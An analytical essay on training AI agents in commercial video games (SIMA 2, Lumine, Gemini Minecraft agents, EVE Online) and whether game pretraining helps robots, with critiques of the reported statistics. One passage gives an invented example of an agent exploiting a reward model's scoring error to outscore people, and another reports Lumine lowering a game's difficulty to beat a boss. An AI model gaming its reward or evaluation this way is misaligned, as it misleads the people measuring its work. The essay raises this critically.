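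The Gunk, an adventure game, is less like SIMA 2's training games. It is dark, follows a story, and gives the player a handheld suction tool for cleaning black and red gunk off a planet. A person gave SIMA 2 instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes, and the agent scanned objects, climbed ledges, jumped over gaps and cleared two areas of gunk. It had never used the suction tool, but it worked out from the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" that it had to hold down the left mouse button.

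Commercial games are full of such prompts because studios want new players to learn quickly. An agent that reads well can use them in place of experience, which is a real ability, but one that will help less where nothing labels the right action. The team did not try to go further in The Gunk and give no success rate, so it is a demonstration and not a measurement. (They also had the agent find its way around photorealistic worlds that Genie 3, a world model, generated.)

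### Practising in ASKA without human examples

The SIMA Team then let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA, so for these experiments the game was no longer held out. The full loop has four steps:

1. A Gemini model, the task setter, gives SIMA 2 an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from where it is.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model, the reward model, scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success.
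4. The team train SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the improved agent goes back into the game.

Nobody has to demonstrate the tasks or write a separate check for each one. The task setter can also use the scores to give the agent more practice at whatever it does badly.

To see whether the practice itself worked, the team first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, going to sleep in the shelter and opening the menu of a workshop hut. At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people who had at least a few hours' experience of ASKA. It had learned, for example, to recognise a rain collector and to put out a campfire.

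The same kind of Gemini score was used both to train the agent and to measure its success, which weakens the claim that it beat people. Training makes any high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that the reward model scores too highly by mistake. Suppose the reward model gives 80 for a success and 30 for a failure, but mistakes standing beside the shelter at nightfall for sleeping in it. A person who sleeps in the shelter in 60% of attempts, and fails in the rest in ways the model recognises, averages 60. An agent that sleeps there in 30% of attempts and stands beside it in 65% averages 77.5, although it succeeds half as often.

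That example is invented, and nothing in the results shows that SIMA 2 exploited such an error. The team adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts, but they used a small set of attempts. A score that is accurate for ordinary play may also be less accurate for an agent trained to maximise it. The rubric also penalises unnecessary actions, which puts people at a disadvantage. A person who looks around on the way to the berries may score lower than an agent that walks straight to them, even if both pick them.

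Progress through the game is better evidence than Gemini's score for a video, because whether a player has built a shelter doesn't depend on Gemini's judgement. For this test the team ran the full loop and told the task setter to concentrate on skills that advance the game. ASKA's crafting menu is quite unlike those in the training games, and SIMA 2 had trouble with it until the task setter set it tasks to practise using the menu. A person then gave the improved agent instructions for working through ASKA's technology tree, the series of things a player must make to summon a first villager. Within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than SIMA 1 or the original SIMA 2.

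This makes it likely that the agent learned real skills from its own attempts. The team reports no human result for the same hour, so the comparison does not show whether the agent outperforms people. A person also chose the instructions, so the test mainly measured how well the agent carried out steps rather than how well it planned them.

The team could have checked more directly by reporting the improved agent's results from their existing programs, which detect success in ASKA from the text on the screen, or by asking human raters to judge its videos alongside the human players'. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in GTAGym by reading success from the state of the game engine.

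### Lumine, trained on one game

SIMA 2's success rates come from set tasks, and a person guided it through the longer stretches of ASKA and The Gunk. ByteDance Seed's *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that plays for hours without such guidance. The agent's gameplay data comes entirely from Genshin Impact, an online role-playing game with a large open world, real-time combat, puzzles and many menus.

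ByteDance Seed collected 2,424 hours of recordings from contractors who started new accounts and played through Mondstadt, the game's first nation, in about 30 hours each. After removing most of the idle time, the team used the remaining 1,731 hours to train a pretrained vision-language model with seven billion parameters to predict the players' actions. They then trained it on 200 hours of play with instructions, and finally on 15 hours for which annotators had written down the reasoning behind the players' decisions.

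Lumine receives one frame every 200 milliseconds. For each frame, it outputs one mouse movement and six successive sets of key presses, so it can change keys 30 times a second. It writes out a thought only when it needs a new plan. The first key presses are usually ready after about 114 milliseconds, but writing a thought first raises this to about 234 and leaves the character briefly idle.

For the long missions, the only instruction was to complete the main storyline:

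| Mission | Gameplay data from it | Lumine's time | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genshin Impact, Mondstadt Act I | Actions and written thoughts | 56 minutes | 53 minutes (experts), 78 minutes (newcomers) |
| Mondstadt Acts II and III | Actions only | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours (experts) |
| Wuthering Waves, first two missions | None | 107 minutes | 101 minutes (newcomers) |
| Honkai: Star Rail, first chapter and start of the second | None | 7 hours | 4.7 hours (newcomers) |
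| Black Myth: Wukong | None | Could not complete longer tasks | Not given |

Act I was a very familiar test because the written thoughts came from recordings of people playing that same act. Lumine also finished Acts II and III, taking about 30% longer than expert players. It played them on an account that ByteDance Seed had prepared so that the game's rank requirements wouldn't block it. The entire Mondstadt storyline took it a little over five and a half hours.

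The human times are only a rough guide. ByteDance Seed cautions that players differ a lot, since some skip all the dialogue and others follow the story closely. An agent that clicks through conversations therefore saves time without playing any better. One of the newcomer averages also comes from only five people.

For most missions, the Lumine paper gives a single time and no success rate over repeated runs. The exception is Act I, which was split into five parts that Lumine attempted three times each. It succeeded in 14 of the 15 attempts. At that rate, it would complete all five parts without a failure about 71% of the time, if the parts are independent. A version without the training on written thoughts succeeded in ten of the 15 attempts. It tended to get distracted by enemies or puzzles and lose track of the mission.

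Lumine also travelled to Liyue, a mountainous nation of Genshin Impact that was absent from its training data. For the first hour, it did about as well there as in Mondstadt. Later it switched off quest tracking by mistake, treated a failed attempt to switch it back on as successful, and wandered the map for about two hours before reopening the quest menu and finishing the mission.

### Does Lumine undermine the case for variety?

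Lumine shows that an agent can play some new games without training on many games. But Lumine's performance fell as the games became less like Genshin Impact. It was 6% slower than newcomers in Wuthering Waves, which has similar controls, combat and exploration, and about 50% slower in Honkai: Star Rail, which has turn-based combat. In Black Myth: Wukong, which has realistic graphics and much harder combat, it showed only basic competence.

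Much of what transferred was probably knowledge of conventions these games share. In both Genshin Impact and Star Rail, for example, the player presses E to use a character's skill, so Lumine could get through battles clumsily without having learned how they worked. Some skills in Star Rail also require the player to choose a target. Lumine never learned to do this, although it sometimes pressed the right key by chance. It lost to the final boss repeatedly, then lowered the difficulty and narrowly won.

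Pretraining must have contributed too, since Lumine could read prompts and menus in games it had never played, but it can't be the whole explanation. The underlying model's training data ends before Wuthering Waves came out, so it is unlikely to have covered that game. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than Lumine on simple tasks in Genshin Impact, even though the game paused while they generated their responses. Gemini models without training on game actions completed at most 7% of tasks in SIMA 2's training environments.

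Genshin Impact has varied scenery, puzzles and menus. On a set of short tasks in the game, the agent Lumine did about as well with unfamiliar characters in new regions as with familiar ones, because the game shows characters' names above their heads. It did somewhat worse at finding unfamiliar items, which it had to recognise by sight, and at fighting enemies whose attacks it had never seen.

The mistakes Lumine made in other games are the best argument for training on more of them. It tried to jump across gaps in Star Rail, where characters cannot jump. In Black Myth: Wukong, which hides the health display during exploration, Lumine mistook exploration for a cutscene and waited for it to end. It had learned habits that work in Genshin Impact and had no experience of games where they fail. Training on even one game without a jump button might have taught it to check whether it could jump.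 ByteDance Seed did not test whether spreading the same number of training hours over several games would help.

Newer results also suggest that an agent can learn part of what it needs from one game. *3A-VLA* (2026) trained a model on combat in a single game, Game for Peace, and tested it in six others without further training. In Minecraft, the model hit an enemy in 25.7% of attempts, against 8.6% for ordinary behaviour cloning. Killing the enemy was harder, with success rates between 10.6% and 21.4% across the six games. The underlying model's pretraining data may have included some of these games.

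The evidence from Lumine is therefore consistent with Magne and colleagues' results for NitroGen, in which general combat skills carried over to a new game much better than skill with game-specific mechanics. An agent can evidently learn a lot about a genre from one large game, but training on that game alone is a poor way to find out which of those lessons apply only to it.

### Memory, precision and long tasks

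Lumine keeps the last 20 frames, or four seconds of play, along with its most recent thought. This short memory caused some failures. In one mission, three quest markors pointed to different places. Each marker disappeared when Lumine reached it, and the agent headed for another, going back and forth among the three. In another mission, a wall blocked the direct route to the marker. Lumine would start on a detour, lose all record of the wall, and turn back towards the marker.

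Storing more frames doesn't necessarily solve this. On short tasks, Lumine did best with ten frames and got worse with more, possibly because most of its training clips had fewer than 20 frames. More frames also take longer to process, so the SIMA Team keeps SIMA 2's memory short.

They get around this by adding Gemini Pro, a larger and slower model. At intervals it reviews the recent video, writes a summary for its own later use and gives SIMA 2 the next instruction. SIMA 2 alone usually acts only on its current instruction. In one test, a user told the combined system to do the opposite of whatever it was told next, and it went left when told to go right. Summaries may not be enough for a game like EVE Online, where Moufarek and Bolton want agents to retain knowledge for far longer than a current model's context window allows.

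Precise control in real time is also difficult. In NYU Tandon's article, Togelius calls playing this way from vision alone "hard mode". On high ground, a version of Lumine that saw only one frame at a time never beat the Eye of the Storm, a flying enemy that lands only briefly. The agent aimed too slowly and dodged too late.

Delay also made this version overshoot menu buttons. The frame it received didn't yet show the effect of its last mouse movement, so it moved the mouse again. Giving the model its recent actions largely fixed this.

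Nearly half of Lumine's failures on short tasks came from misreading the scene, often by missing a small item that blended into the background. Similar mistakes may partly explain why SIMA 2 has trouble gathering resources. Poor control caused the fewest of Lumine's failures. Others came from not knowing the right approach. Lumine succeeded in one of five attempts when the instruction was just to collect an object floating in the air, but in every attempt when the instruction included climbing a nearby pillar first.

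Agents also have trouble telling whether they have finished a step. The SIMA Team acknowledge this weakness in SIMA 2. Of the 593 thoughts Lumine wrote during Act I, 8.8% contained errors. The second most common error was assuming that it had already achieved a goal, and later thoughts built on the mistake. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) adds a separate detector for completed steps to a Minecraft agent that uses the screen, keyboard and mouse.

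Similar problems appear in tests of general-purpose models. Luo and colleagues found that agents often make progress towards an objective without reaching it, even when the game pauses while they think. Ouyang and colleagues give an example from GameWorld, in which an agent played a browser version of Minecraft. Its individual actions looked sensible and brought it closer to the target, but it never got there.

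Lumine's five-hour playthrough of a Genshin Impact storyline is impressive, but it required less planning than its length suggests. The game breaks the story into small steps and usually marks the next destination in gold. When the marker disappeared, Lumine was likely to go the wrong way.

Minecraft gives the player much less guidance, and agents that play it from the screen still work on fairly early goals. HiSTEVE scored 85.0% on one set of basic tasks and 37.4% on another, and its demonstration of a long task is crafting an iron pickaxe from scratch. Faldor and colleagues report that the four Gemini agents that beat the game by writing programs had iron tools after 14 minutes, although they died 605 times before they killed the dragon. An agent that plays from the screen has to do all the seeing and moving itself while following a plan that takes many hours.

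## What do games leave out of having a body in the world?

Even an agent that plays from the screen controls only part of its character's movement. It decides where the character goes and which key to press, and the game works out how the arms and legs move. To pick up a mug, for example, the agent may only have to press a key, and the game animates the reach and grasp.

To pick up a mug from a table in a typical game, the agent turns the camera until the mug is in the middle of the screen, walks closer until a prompt such as "E: pick up" appears, and presses E. The game checks that the character is close enough, plays an animation of an arm reaching out, and takes the mug off the table. The animation looks the same whether the mug is full or empty, and the pickup succeeds even if the character's fingers pass through the handle.

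To pick up a mug, a robot first has to estimate from its cameras where the mug is and which way the handle points. It then has to choose where to grip and find a path for its arm that doesn't knock over nearby objects. An arm often has seven joints, and the gripper is an eighth thing to control. If the movement takes four seconds and the robot sets a new target for each of the eight 50 times a second, it has to choose 1,600 numbers, whereas a game agent chooses one key. Most of these numbers are close to the ones before, which makes the task easier than choosing 1,600 unrelated numbers, but an error of a centimetre near the end can push the mug over.

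### Keeping hold of the mug

Suppose two fingers grip the mug from opposite sides, each pressing with a force N. The mug stays in the grip if friction can support it:

2μN ≥ m(g + a)

Here m is the mug's mass, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), a is the upward acceleration of the lift, and μ is the coefficient of friction, a measure of how well the two surfaces grip each other. If a full mug has a mass of 0.6 kg and μ is 0.5, each finger must press with about 5.9 newtons to lift it at a steady speed. Accelerating it upwards at 2 m/s² raises this to 7.1 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ falls to 0.2, even a steady lift takes 14.7 newtons.

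The robot usually doesn't know μ or how full the mug is. It can't always squeeze as hard as possible, because that would crush something like a paper cup. A sensible approach is to grip fairly gently and tighten when the mug starts to slip, but the robot has to react quickly. If the grip supports only 80% of the weight, the mug slides down with a fifth of the acceleration of free fall. After 10 milliseconds it has slipped by 0.1 millimetres, which a good touch sensor might detect and a camera probably wouldn't. After 200 milliseconds it has slipped by about 4 centimetres and may be out of the fingers altogether. Lumine receives a new frame only every 200 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many fights in Genshin Impact but too slow for catching a slipping mug.

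The key press hides other aspects of having a body too:

- Proprioception is the sense of where one's own limbs are and what forces act on them. A robot needs to know the angle of its elbow to work out where its hand is. A game character's hand goes wherever the animation puts it.
- Balance matters if the robot has legs. Leaning over a table with a full mug shifts its weight, and its hips and legs have to compensate.
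- Wear changes the robot over time. Its rubber finger pads become smooth and its joints loosen, so a grip that worked in January may fail in June. A Minecraft pickaxe wears out as well, but it digs just as fast on its last use as on its first.
- Sensor noise makes the robot's information unreliable. Glare from the glaze can hide the edge of the mug, and a joint sensor may be slightly off. A game draws every frame from exact positions.

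The Gemini agents that beat Minecraft were even further from this, because their software library gave them those positions directly. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the library also revealed blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

All of this can be simulated in principle. Abi Raad and colleagues point to physics simulators such as MuJoCo, which robotics researchers use to train low-level control. But a commercial studio has little reason to calculate the forces on a character's fingertips, because the player can't feel them or adjust a single finger. The screen and keyboard are therefore as much of an obstacle as the game's physics. A vibrating gamepad gives the player a crude sense of touch, but NitroGen, which plays with a virtual gamepad, receives only images. Virtual-reality games come somewhat closer because players reach for things with their own hands, but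 they still can't feel the weight of what they pick up.

### Finding the mug needs no touch

Supporters of game training can reply that much of the work of fetching a mug comes before the robot touches it. A robot asked for the blue mug has to interpret the request, find the kitchen, search the shelves, and keep track of where it has looked.

Games do exercise these skills. *SIMA 2* describes a user telling the agent to go up to the second floor, turn left into the room with the tentacle, and get a virtual-reality headset from the end of the hall. The agent carried out the steps in order and reported its progress. A robot in an office could be given much the same instruction.

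In another demonstration, SIMA 2 worked with the larger Gemini Pro model to build a campfire from a diagram. It worked out that it needed wood and stone, then chose the campfire from a menu and placed it on the ground. The planning is relevant to robots, since anyone building a real fire also has to gather the materials first. But the game assembled the campfire, so SIMA 2 didn't have to arrange the wood and stone itself.

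The SIMA Team bring up Moravec's paradox, the observation that some intellectual tasks, such as chess, are easier for AI than the physical skills people use without thinking. Their examples of these skills are clearing a dinner table and finding a way through a cluttered room. Games give agents far more practice at moving through rooms than at tasks like clearing a table.

How much that practice helps depends on where robots fail. Suppose a robot finds the right room 95% of the time, finds the mug there 95% of the time, and then picks it up 60% of the time. It succeeds in 54% of attempts overall. Perfect navigation and search would raise this only to 60%, while improving the grasp to 95% would raise it to 86%. A robot that grasps well but often gets lost would gain more from better navigation.

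Some robots also take commands much like a game's. A person can drive many wheeled and four-legged robots with a joystick, while software on the robot controls the motors and keeps it upright. The SIMA Team suggest that an agent like theirs might eventually control a real robot through a keyboard and mouse. This seems quite practical for moving around. It could even work for the mug, if one key moved the gripper a centimetre to the left and another closed it.

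But when an object slips, the robot still has to detect it and tighten its grip within a few hundredths of a second. If the robot's own software does this, the game agent doesn't need to have learned it. The agent then decides what to pick up and when, and somebody else has to solve the hard part of the grasp. Experiments on robots would have to show whether this division works in practice.

### A world made for players

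Games also leave out some difficulties that have nothing to do with physics, because designers want people to be able to finish them. Togelius told the podcaster Seufert, in *AI and video games (with Julian Togelius)*, that a well-designed game is extremely good at teaching people to play it. He drew on a theory, popularised by the game designer Raph Koster, that games are fun because they keep pushing us slightly beyond what we can already do. An agent in such a game meets problems of roughly the right difficulty in roughly the right order, which it would not in a real kitchen.

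Togelius also describes almost all games as abstractions of some real activity. Tetris, for example, keeps the problem of fitting shapes together when stacking things but leaves out the possibility that the stack will topple. Picking up a mug in a game similarly keeps the decision to take the mug but leaves out nearly everything else.

Games often label the physical interactions they do include. In many games, a prompt appears over a mug if the player can take it, while the plates next to it are scenery that can't be moved. Once taken, the mug appears in an inventory, and the character may be able to carry it along with an axe and twelve logs and still have both hands free. A real kitchen has no text to show that the mug's handle is cracked, that the coffee is still hot, or that the mug belongs to a colleague who doesn't like other people using it.

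SIMA 2 relied on on-screen text to find out what the egg-shaped plants in No Man's Sky were made of. To learn this about a real plant, a robot would have to recognise it, take a sample or ask someone.

The difference is one of degree, though, because people design real places for people too. Doors have signs that say "push", medicine bottles have labels, and a mug's handle shows where to hold it. An agent that has learned in games to look for written clues should find some in an office or a hospital, but fewer in a forest or a sink full of dishes.

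Players can also set themselves goals that the designer never planned for. Togelius and his son have finished Super Mario Wonder but still replay its levels to try out new ideas that may not work, such as carrying each other around. Abi Raad and colleagues mention the instruction "see if you can jump over this chasm", to which the right answer may be that the character can't. However, SIMA 2's reinforcement learning left out tasks that people couldn't complete in time, so the agent probably had little practice at recognising impossible requests. A household robot would need to do this if, for example, someone asked it for a mug they had left at work.

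Game physics can also reward solutions that would fail outside the game. In Minecraft, crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. One of the Gemini agents worked out that a player could reach them without a pickaxe by stacking dirt under its feet to rise beside a pillar, punching the crystal, and digging back down by hand. Faldor and colleagues report that the team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes. A real column of loose dirt one metre wide would collapse long before anyone reached the top.

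### Harder and easier

Some of the differences don't count against games, as Togelius implies with the phrase "harder and easier" in NYU Tandon's article. The mug is a good example of what is harder.

There are also good reasons to agree with the other half of his remark. A robot usually has the same body from one day to the next, and gravity is the same in every kitchen. An agent that moves from Goat Simulator 3 to Space Engineers changes from a goat that can lick and headbutt things to an astronaut with a jetpack, and has to work out again what its body can do. Lumine tried to jump in a game that has no jumping, a mistake that a robot with one familiar body would be much less likely to make. Most kitchens also have no enemies in them, and a robot that isn't sure which mug to take can often stop and look again.

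Training on a variety of games gives an agent practice in adapting to new bodies and rules, but a household robot seldom has to do that. The robot has to handle things by touch all day, and games give an agent almost no practice at this. Practice in adapting might be more useful to a company that wants one model to control many kinds of robot, or to a robot that has to cope with a damaged arm.

Real life is not always as stable as most games, whose rules stay fixed until the studio releases an update. Togelius, who also works on AI for finance, told Seufert that a trading strategy that made money yesterday may lose money today because the market has changed. A kitchen is somewhere in between, since the laws of physics don't change but people move the mugs.

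### Failure and the restart button

Researchers can load a saved game when a game agent fails, but when a robot drops a mug, somebody has to sweep up the pieces. Abi Raad and colleagues treat being able to restart as an advantage, for example after an agent crashes a spaceship. Using games also lets them avoid the cost of robot hardware and the slow work of collecting data with it.

An agent can fail in a game without breaking anything real or hurting anyone, which is a very strong argument for training it there. A robot that practised lifting a real mug 10,000 times and dropped it in one attempt out of five would break 2,000 mugs, and many other tasks it might need to learn are more dangerous. But the argument applies to simulation in general, because research environments can offer the same safety.

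But an agent may learn to treat failure as harmless. In Minecraft, a player who dies returns to their bed. The Gemini agents jumped into the void between attempts to kill the dragon because this was the quickest way home. At one point all four did so within six minutes, since the dragon had got stuck and would reset only once everyone had left. People use the same shortcut, and it is sensible under Minecraft's rules, but a robot should not learn from it that a dangerous fall is a good way to get somewhere quickly.

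Death did have consequences for the Gemini agents, however. Dead players drop what they are carrying, and the items vanish after a few minutes. One agent burned to death with twelve portions of blaze powder, which the team needed to find and open the portal to the dragon. Another later drowned while carrying all twelve finished items, and a teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished. Minecraft also has a Hardcore mode, in which dead players can't come back to life. So commercial games can make losses matter, even if researchers keep a backup.

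What the agent learns from a loss depends on how researchers train it. If it earns rewards only for completing tasks, as SIMA 2 mostly did, those rewards don't discourage it from breaking a plate while fetching a mug. Imitating people might make it more careful, but people are not very careful with such objects in games. Researchers could subtract points for damage if they had a way to detect it.

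### What the games have and the agents don't use

Some omissions come from the way people play commercial games, while others come from the choices researchers have made so far:

| What is missing | Do commercial games have it? | What current agents get |
|---|---|---|
| Touch, force and slip | Almost none, apart from a vibrating gamepad | None |
| Balance and a sense of one's limbs | Rarely, since the animation takes care of both | Only what is visible on the screen |
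| Sound | Yes, in nearly every game | SIMA 2 receives only pictures |
| Other people | Yes, in multiplayer games | Mostly single-player games with scripted characters |
| Long campaigns | Yes, often lasting tens of hours | Mostly tasks of seconds or minutes, with exceptions such as Lumine |
| Lasting losses | Yes, in some games | Saved games and second lives |

Sound is probably the easiest of these to add. A player can hear an enemy approaching from behind, and a robot could hear a mug crack or a person call from the next room. Gemini can already process audio, although the SIMA Team have mostly explored its ability to take instructions as pictures. Sound would give the model more to process, though, and SIMA 2's memory is already short.

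Other people are a more serious omission. If two people reach for the same mug, one of them has to notice and give way. A robot may also need to hand the mug to someone, or tell from their face that it has picked the wrong one. Single-player games such as Hydroneer have characters who ask the player to make things for them, but a character who follows a script won't change its mind halfway through or take offence.

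The Minecraft run shows that games can support much richer cooperation. The four Gemini agents divided up the work in the game's chat and warned each other about dangers. One second after burning to death, one agent reported coming back with the blaze powder, and another pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. But all four used the same model and had the same goal, which makes cooperation much easier than among strangers. They also played through code, whereas an agent that plays from the screen would have to read the chat, type replies and watch its teammates while controlling its character.

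Current tests also tend to be short. SIMA 1's instructions usually had a ten-second limit, which is long enough to pick up a mug but not to keep a kitchen tidy for a month. Keeping it tidy requires remembering where things belong, noticing that the coffee is running out, and dealing with the effects of last week's mistakes. A commercial game could test something similar, because players often return to the same Valheim settlement for weeks. But tests usually start each task from a saved game, so agents don't face these long-term demands.

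### EVE Online

Google DeepMind's work with EVE Online is the most direct attempt so far to fill these gaps. In the game, released in 2003, thousands of players share a single universe, where they trade across thousands of star systems, form alliances and fight wars. Hilmar Pétursson, chief executive of the game's studio, Fenris Creations, describes it as a sandbox of "lasting consequences".

According to Gematsu's *CCP Games rebrands to Fenris Creations following split from Pearl Abyss* (2026), the studio, formerly CCP Games, announced the partnership in May 2026 as it became independent of its former owner. Google took a minority stake.

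Moufarek and Bolton want to study four abilities in agents there: long-term memory, planning, learning new skills without forgetting old ones, and cooperating, competing and negotiating with many others. These are close to the abilities that short single-player tasks leave out. Their plan is a good reply to the complaint that games can't test such things, but they had no experimental results to report in August 2026.

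The research also starts on an offline copy of the game, running on a local server, where the agents can't affect real players. This is responsible, but it removes much of what makes EVE Online special. Prices in the live game depend on what thousands of people buy and sell. The offline copy has no such players, so researchers would have to supply the other traders, presumably with scripts or more AI agents. They could also undo any loss by restoring the server from a backup, unless they chose to make losses permanent.

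In return, the researchers get an experiment they can repeat, which matters a great deal with such long tasks. At the game's normal speed, an agent working on a three-month plan would get only four attempts a year. The researchers could run many copies at once, and if they control the server, they might also be able to speed up the clock.

The second stage is EVE Frontier, a related game in which players can program structures and change some of the rules. Moufarek and Bolton want to use it to study how people and agents can live in the same world. They would consider bringing agents into the live EVE Online only when the technology is mature, and the same goes for EVE Vanguard, a first-person game that demands quick reactions.

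None of this will help much with the mug. Players in EVE Online mostly fly a ship by choosing commands such as "approach" or "orbit", so it involves less control of a body than Valheim does. Vanguard would be closer, but its future and Frontier's are less certain than they were in the summer. On 1 December, The Escapist's *EVE Online Studio Fenris Cuts Staff Again, Six Months After No-Layoffs Pledge* (2026) reported that Fenris was shrinking its team in Reykjavík and had proposed job cuts in London, mostly among people working on those two games.

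## Does what is learned in games carry over to robots?

An agent can't learn from a game how hard to squeeze a wet mug, but having played games might help it learn this faster on a robot. Transfer from games to robots can mean three different things.

- **Direct control:** the agent that learned in games operates a robot with no further training. The SIMA Team's idea of a robot with keyboard and mouse controls is an example.
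- **Game pretraining:** researchers train a model on games, continue its training on robot demonstrations, and compare it with a model that skipped the games. The key presses are of no further use, but the network keeps whatever else it learned.
- **Borrowed methods:** a technique that worked in games also works on robots, although the robot's network has never seen a game.

Methods borrowed from game research are the easiest kind of carryover to find. VPT labelled Minecraft videos with inferred key presses, and according to *Learning to play* (2025), learning from unlabelled video is now common in robotics too. A video of someone cooking has no motor commands, so most of these robotics projects train a network to produce a code for whatever changed between two frames. The robot model first learns to predict this code, then learns which real commands it corresponds to. But this is a weak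 argument for training agents in games, since a robotics group can use the method without using a game.

The main published experiments test game pretraining.

### D2E: from computer games to a robot arm

In *D2E*, Choi and colleagues built their inverse dynamics model and also tested whether recordings of computer games could make up for a shortage of robot data. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in a month. Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year collecting DROID, a robot dataset that Choi and colleagues describe as similar in size.

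The researchers started with InternVL3-1B, a small vision-language model with no robot training, and trained it to predict players' key presses and mouse movements. One version learned from 259 hours of human recordings. A second also learned from the 1,055 hours of YouTube video that the inverse dynamics model had labelled. They then gave both versions and the original model the same training on robot demonstrations.

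The main test was LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. It has four suites of ten tasks. Spatial varies where the objects are, Object varies which objects there are, Goal varies what the robot has to do, and Long has tasks with several steps. The other tests were Meta-World (more simulated arm tasks), CANVAS (simulated navigation) and one task on a real arm. The table gives success rates in per cent:

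| Test | No games | Human recordings | Human recordings and labelled videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 94.4 | 95.8 | 89.6 |
| LIBERO Object | 97.0 | 98.4 | 98.2 |
| LIBERO Goal | 93.6 | 98.6 | 93.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 54.2 | 93.6 | 87.2 |
| LIBERO average | 84.8 | 96.6 | 92.2 |
| Meta-World | 19.9 | 25.0 | 24.8 |
| CANVAS | 75.3 | 75.3 | 83.3 |
| Real arm | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The scores of 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS come from different versions of the model, although the abstract presents them as the results of one model trained on over 1,300 hours.

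Most of the improvement on LIBERO comes from the Long suite. This may have more to do with how short the robot training was than with games. Choi and colleagues trained for about 15,000 steps, a tenth as many as in the schedule they adapted. The original model's error hardly fell during roughly the first 1,000 steps, while the game-trained version's fell immediately. Game training may therefore have given the model a head start that longer robot training would erase. OpenVLA-OFT, a larger model whose training recipe Choi and colleagues followed, scores 94.5% on Long after pretraining on robot data instead of games.

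The human recordings didn't raise the navigation average on CANVAS at all. This is surprising, because games give an agent a lot of practice at finding its way, and one would expect navigation to benefit most. Only the version with labelled videos improved, and those videos made it worse at handling objects in LIBERO. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends more on precise examples than on a large number of them. This is plausible, given how many key presses their labelling model gets wrong.

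The largest navigation gains came when the robot received misleading instructions. Success rose from 53.3% to 86.7% in a simulated orchard and from 40.0% to 73.3% on a pavement. All the scores in these two settings are multiples of one fifteenth, so each may be based on as few as 15 attempts.

The real robot arm had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. The original model succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, and each of the two game-trained versions succeeded in 24. With so few attempts, the margin of error on the difference is more than 20 percentage points, so this is hardly evidence that game training made a difference.

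D2E compares its game-trained model only with the model without game training, which also had less training overall. The game-trained model's gain could therefore come from the games or from the additional training.

### The same recordings with a stronger robot model

Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, used part of the D2E recordings with InternVLA-A1.5, a model that could already control robots. They selected 394 recordings, totalling 223 hours, of people playing 20 games, including GTA V, Minecraft, Satisfactory, Euro Truck Simulator 2 and several shooters.

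The model is given up to one second of play and learns to predict the player's key presses and mouse movements over the next second. It also learns to produce a summary that helps a separate video model with frozen weights predict how the picture will change. The researchers prevented this summary from drawing on the player's future actions, because a robot won't have that information when it makes predictions.

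After 12,400 updates on games, they switched the model back to its robot outputs. They never converted a key press into a robot movement. They then trained a separate copy on each LIBERO suite for 20,000 updates, did the same with the original model, and tested each task 50 times:

| Suite | Original model | With game training | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 417 of 500 (83.4%) | 463 of 500 (92.6%) | +9.2 |
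| Object | 460 of 500 (92.0%) | 494 of 500 (98.8%) | +6.8 |
| Goal | 442 of 500 (88.4%) | 443 of 500 (88.6%) | +0.2 |
| Long | 399 of 500 (79.8%) | 411 of 500 (82.2%) | +2.4 |
| All | 1,718 of 2,000 (85.90%) | 1,811 of 2,000 (90.55%) | +4.65 |

The game-trained model did better on 24 of the 40 tasks, worse on 10 and equally well on six. It put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14. Its successes at putting alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24, but with alphabet soup and cream cheese they rose from 35 to 47. It's hard to think of a skill from GTA V that would help with the cream cheese task but hurt performance on the tomato sauce one, so much of the difference between tasks is probably due to luck in training.

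That kind of luck also makes the overall result less certain than you would expect from 2,000 attempts. If we count only chance in the attempts, the margin of error on the 4.65-point difference is about two points. But each model was trained only once per suite, so there are just four comparisons. A t-test on the four differences gives p = 0.11, and all four depend on a single run of game training. Zhou and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

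D2E and this study also found the largest gains on different suites. In D2E, Long improved by 39.4 points and Spatial by 1.4, while in this study Long improved by 2.4 and Spatial by 9.2. The starting models were different, which may explain the discrepancy. But if models learned a definite skill from games, such as keeping track of a task with several steps, we'd expect the same suite to improve most in both studies.

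### Would any extra training have worked?

The game stage used 12,400 batches of 128 examples, or about 1.6 million examples. Training on one LIBERO suite used 20,000 batches of 32, or 640,000 examples. Counting both stages, each game-trained copy therefore processed about three and a half times as many examples as the copy that skipped the game stage.

The extra training could have helped even if the model learned nothing about robots from the games. Zhou and colleagues' code for predicting future video differs slightly from the code in the public version of InternVLA-A1.5. Both versions used the new code during robot training, but the game-trained one had already had 12,400 updates to adjust to it. Video of traffic or of people washing up might have helped just as much. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the games from that of additional training.

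To settle the matter, they would need another model that starts from the same point and gets 12,400 updates of the same size on material without games, such as robot recordings or ordinary video. If it also gained four or five points on LIBERO, the games would have contributed nothing special. Two further versions would help to explain any difference that remained:

- One would train on the same game recordings, but with each clip's pictures paired with the key presses from another clip. If it did as well, the model wouldn't have benefited from learning what actions do.
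- The other would skip the games and train on the LIBERO demonstrations for longer, to check whether games just save time.

The researchers would have to repeat all of this with several random seeds. With three seeds, each additional version would take three runs of pretraining or extended training and up to twelve runs of robot training.

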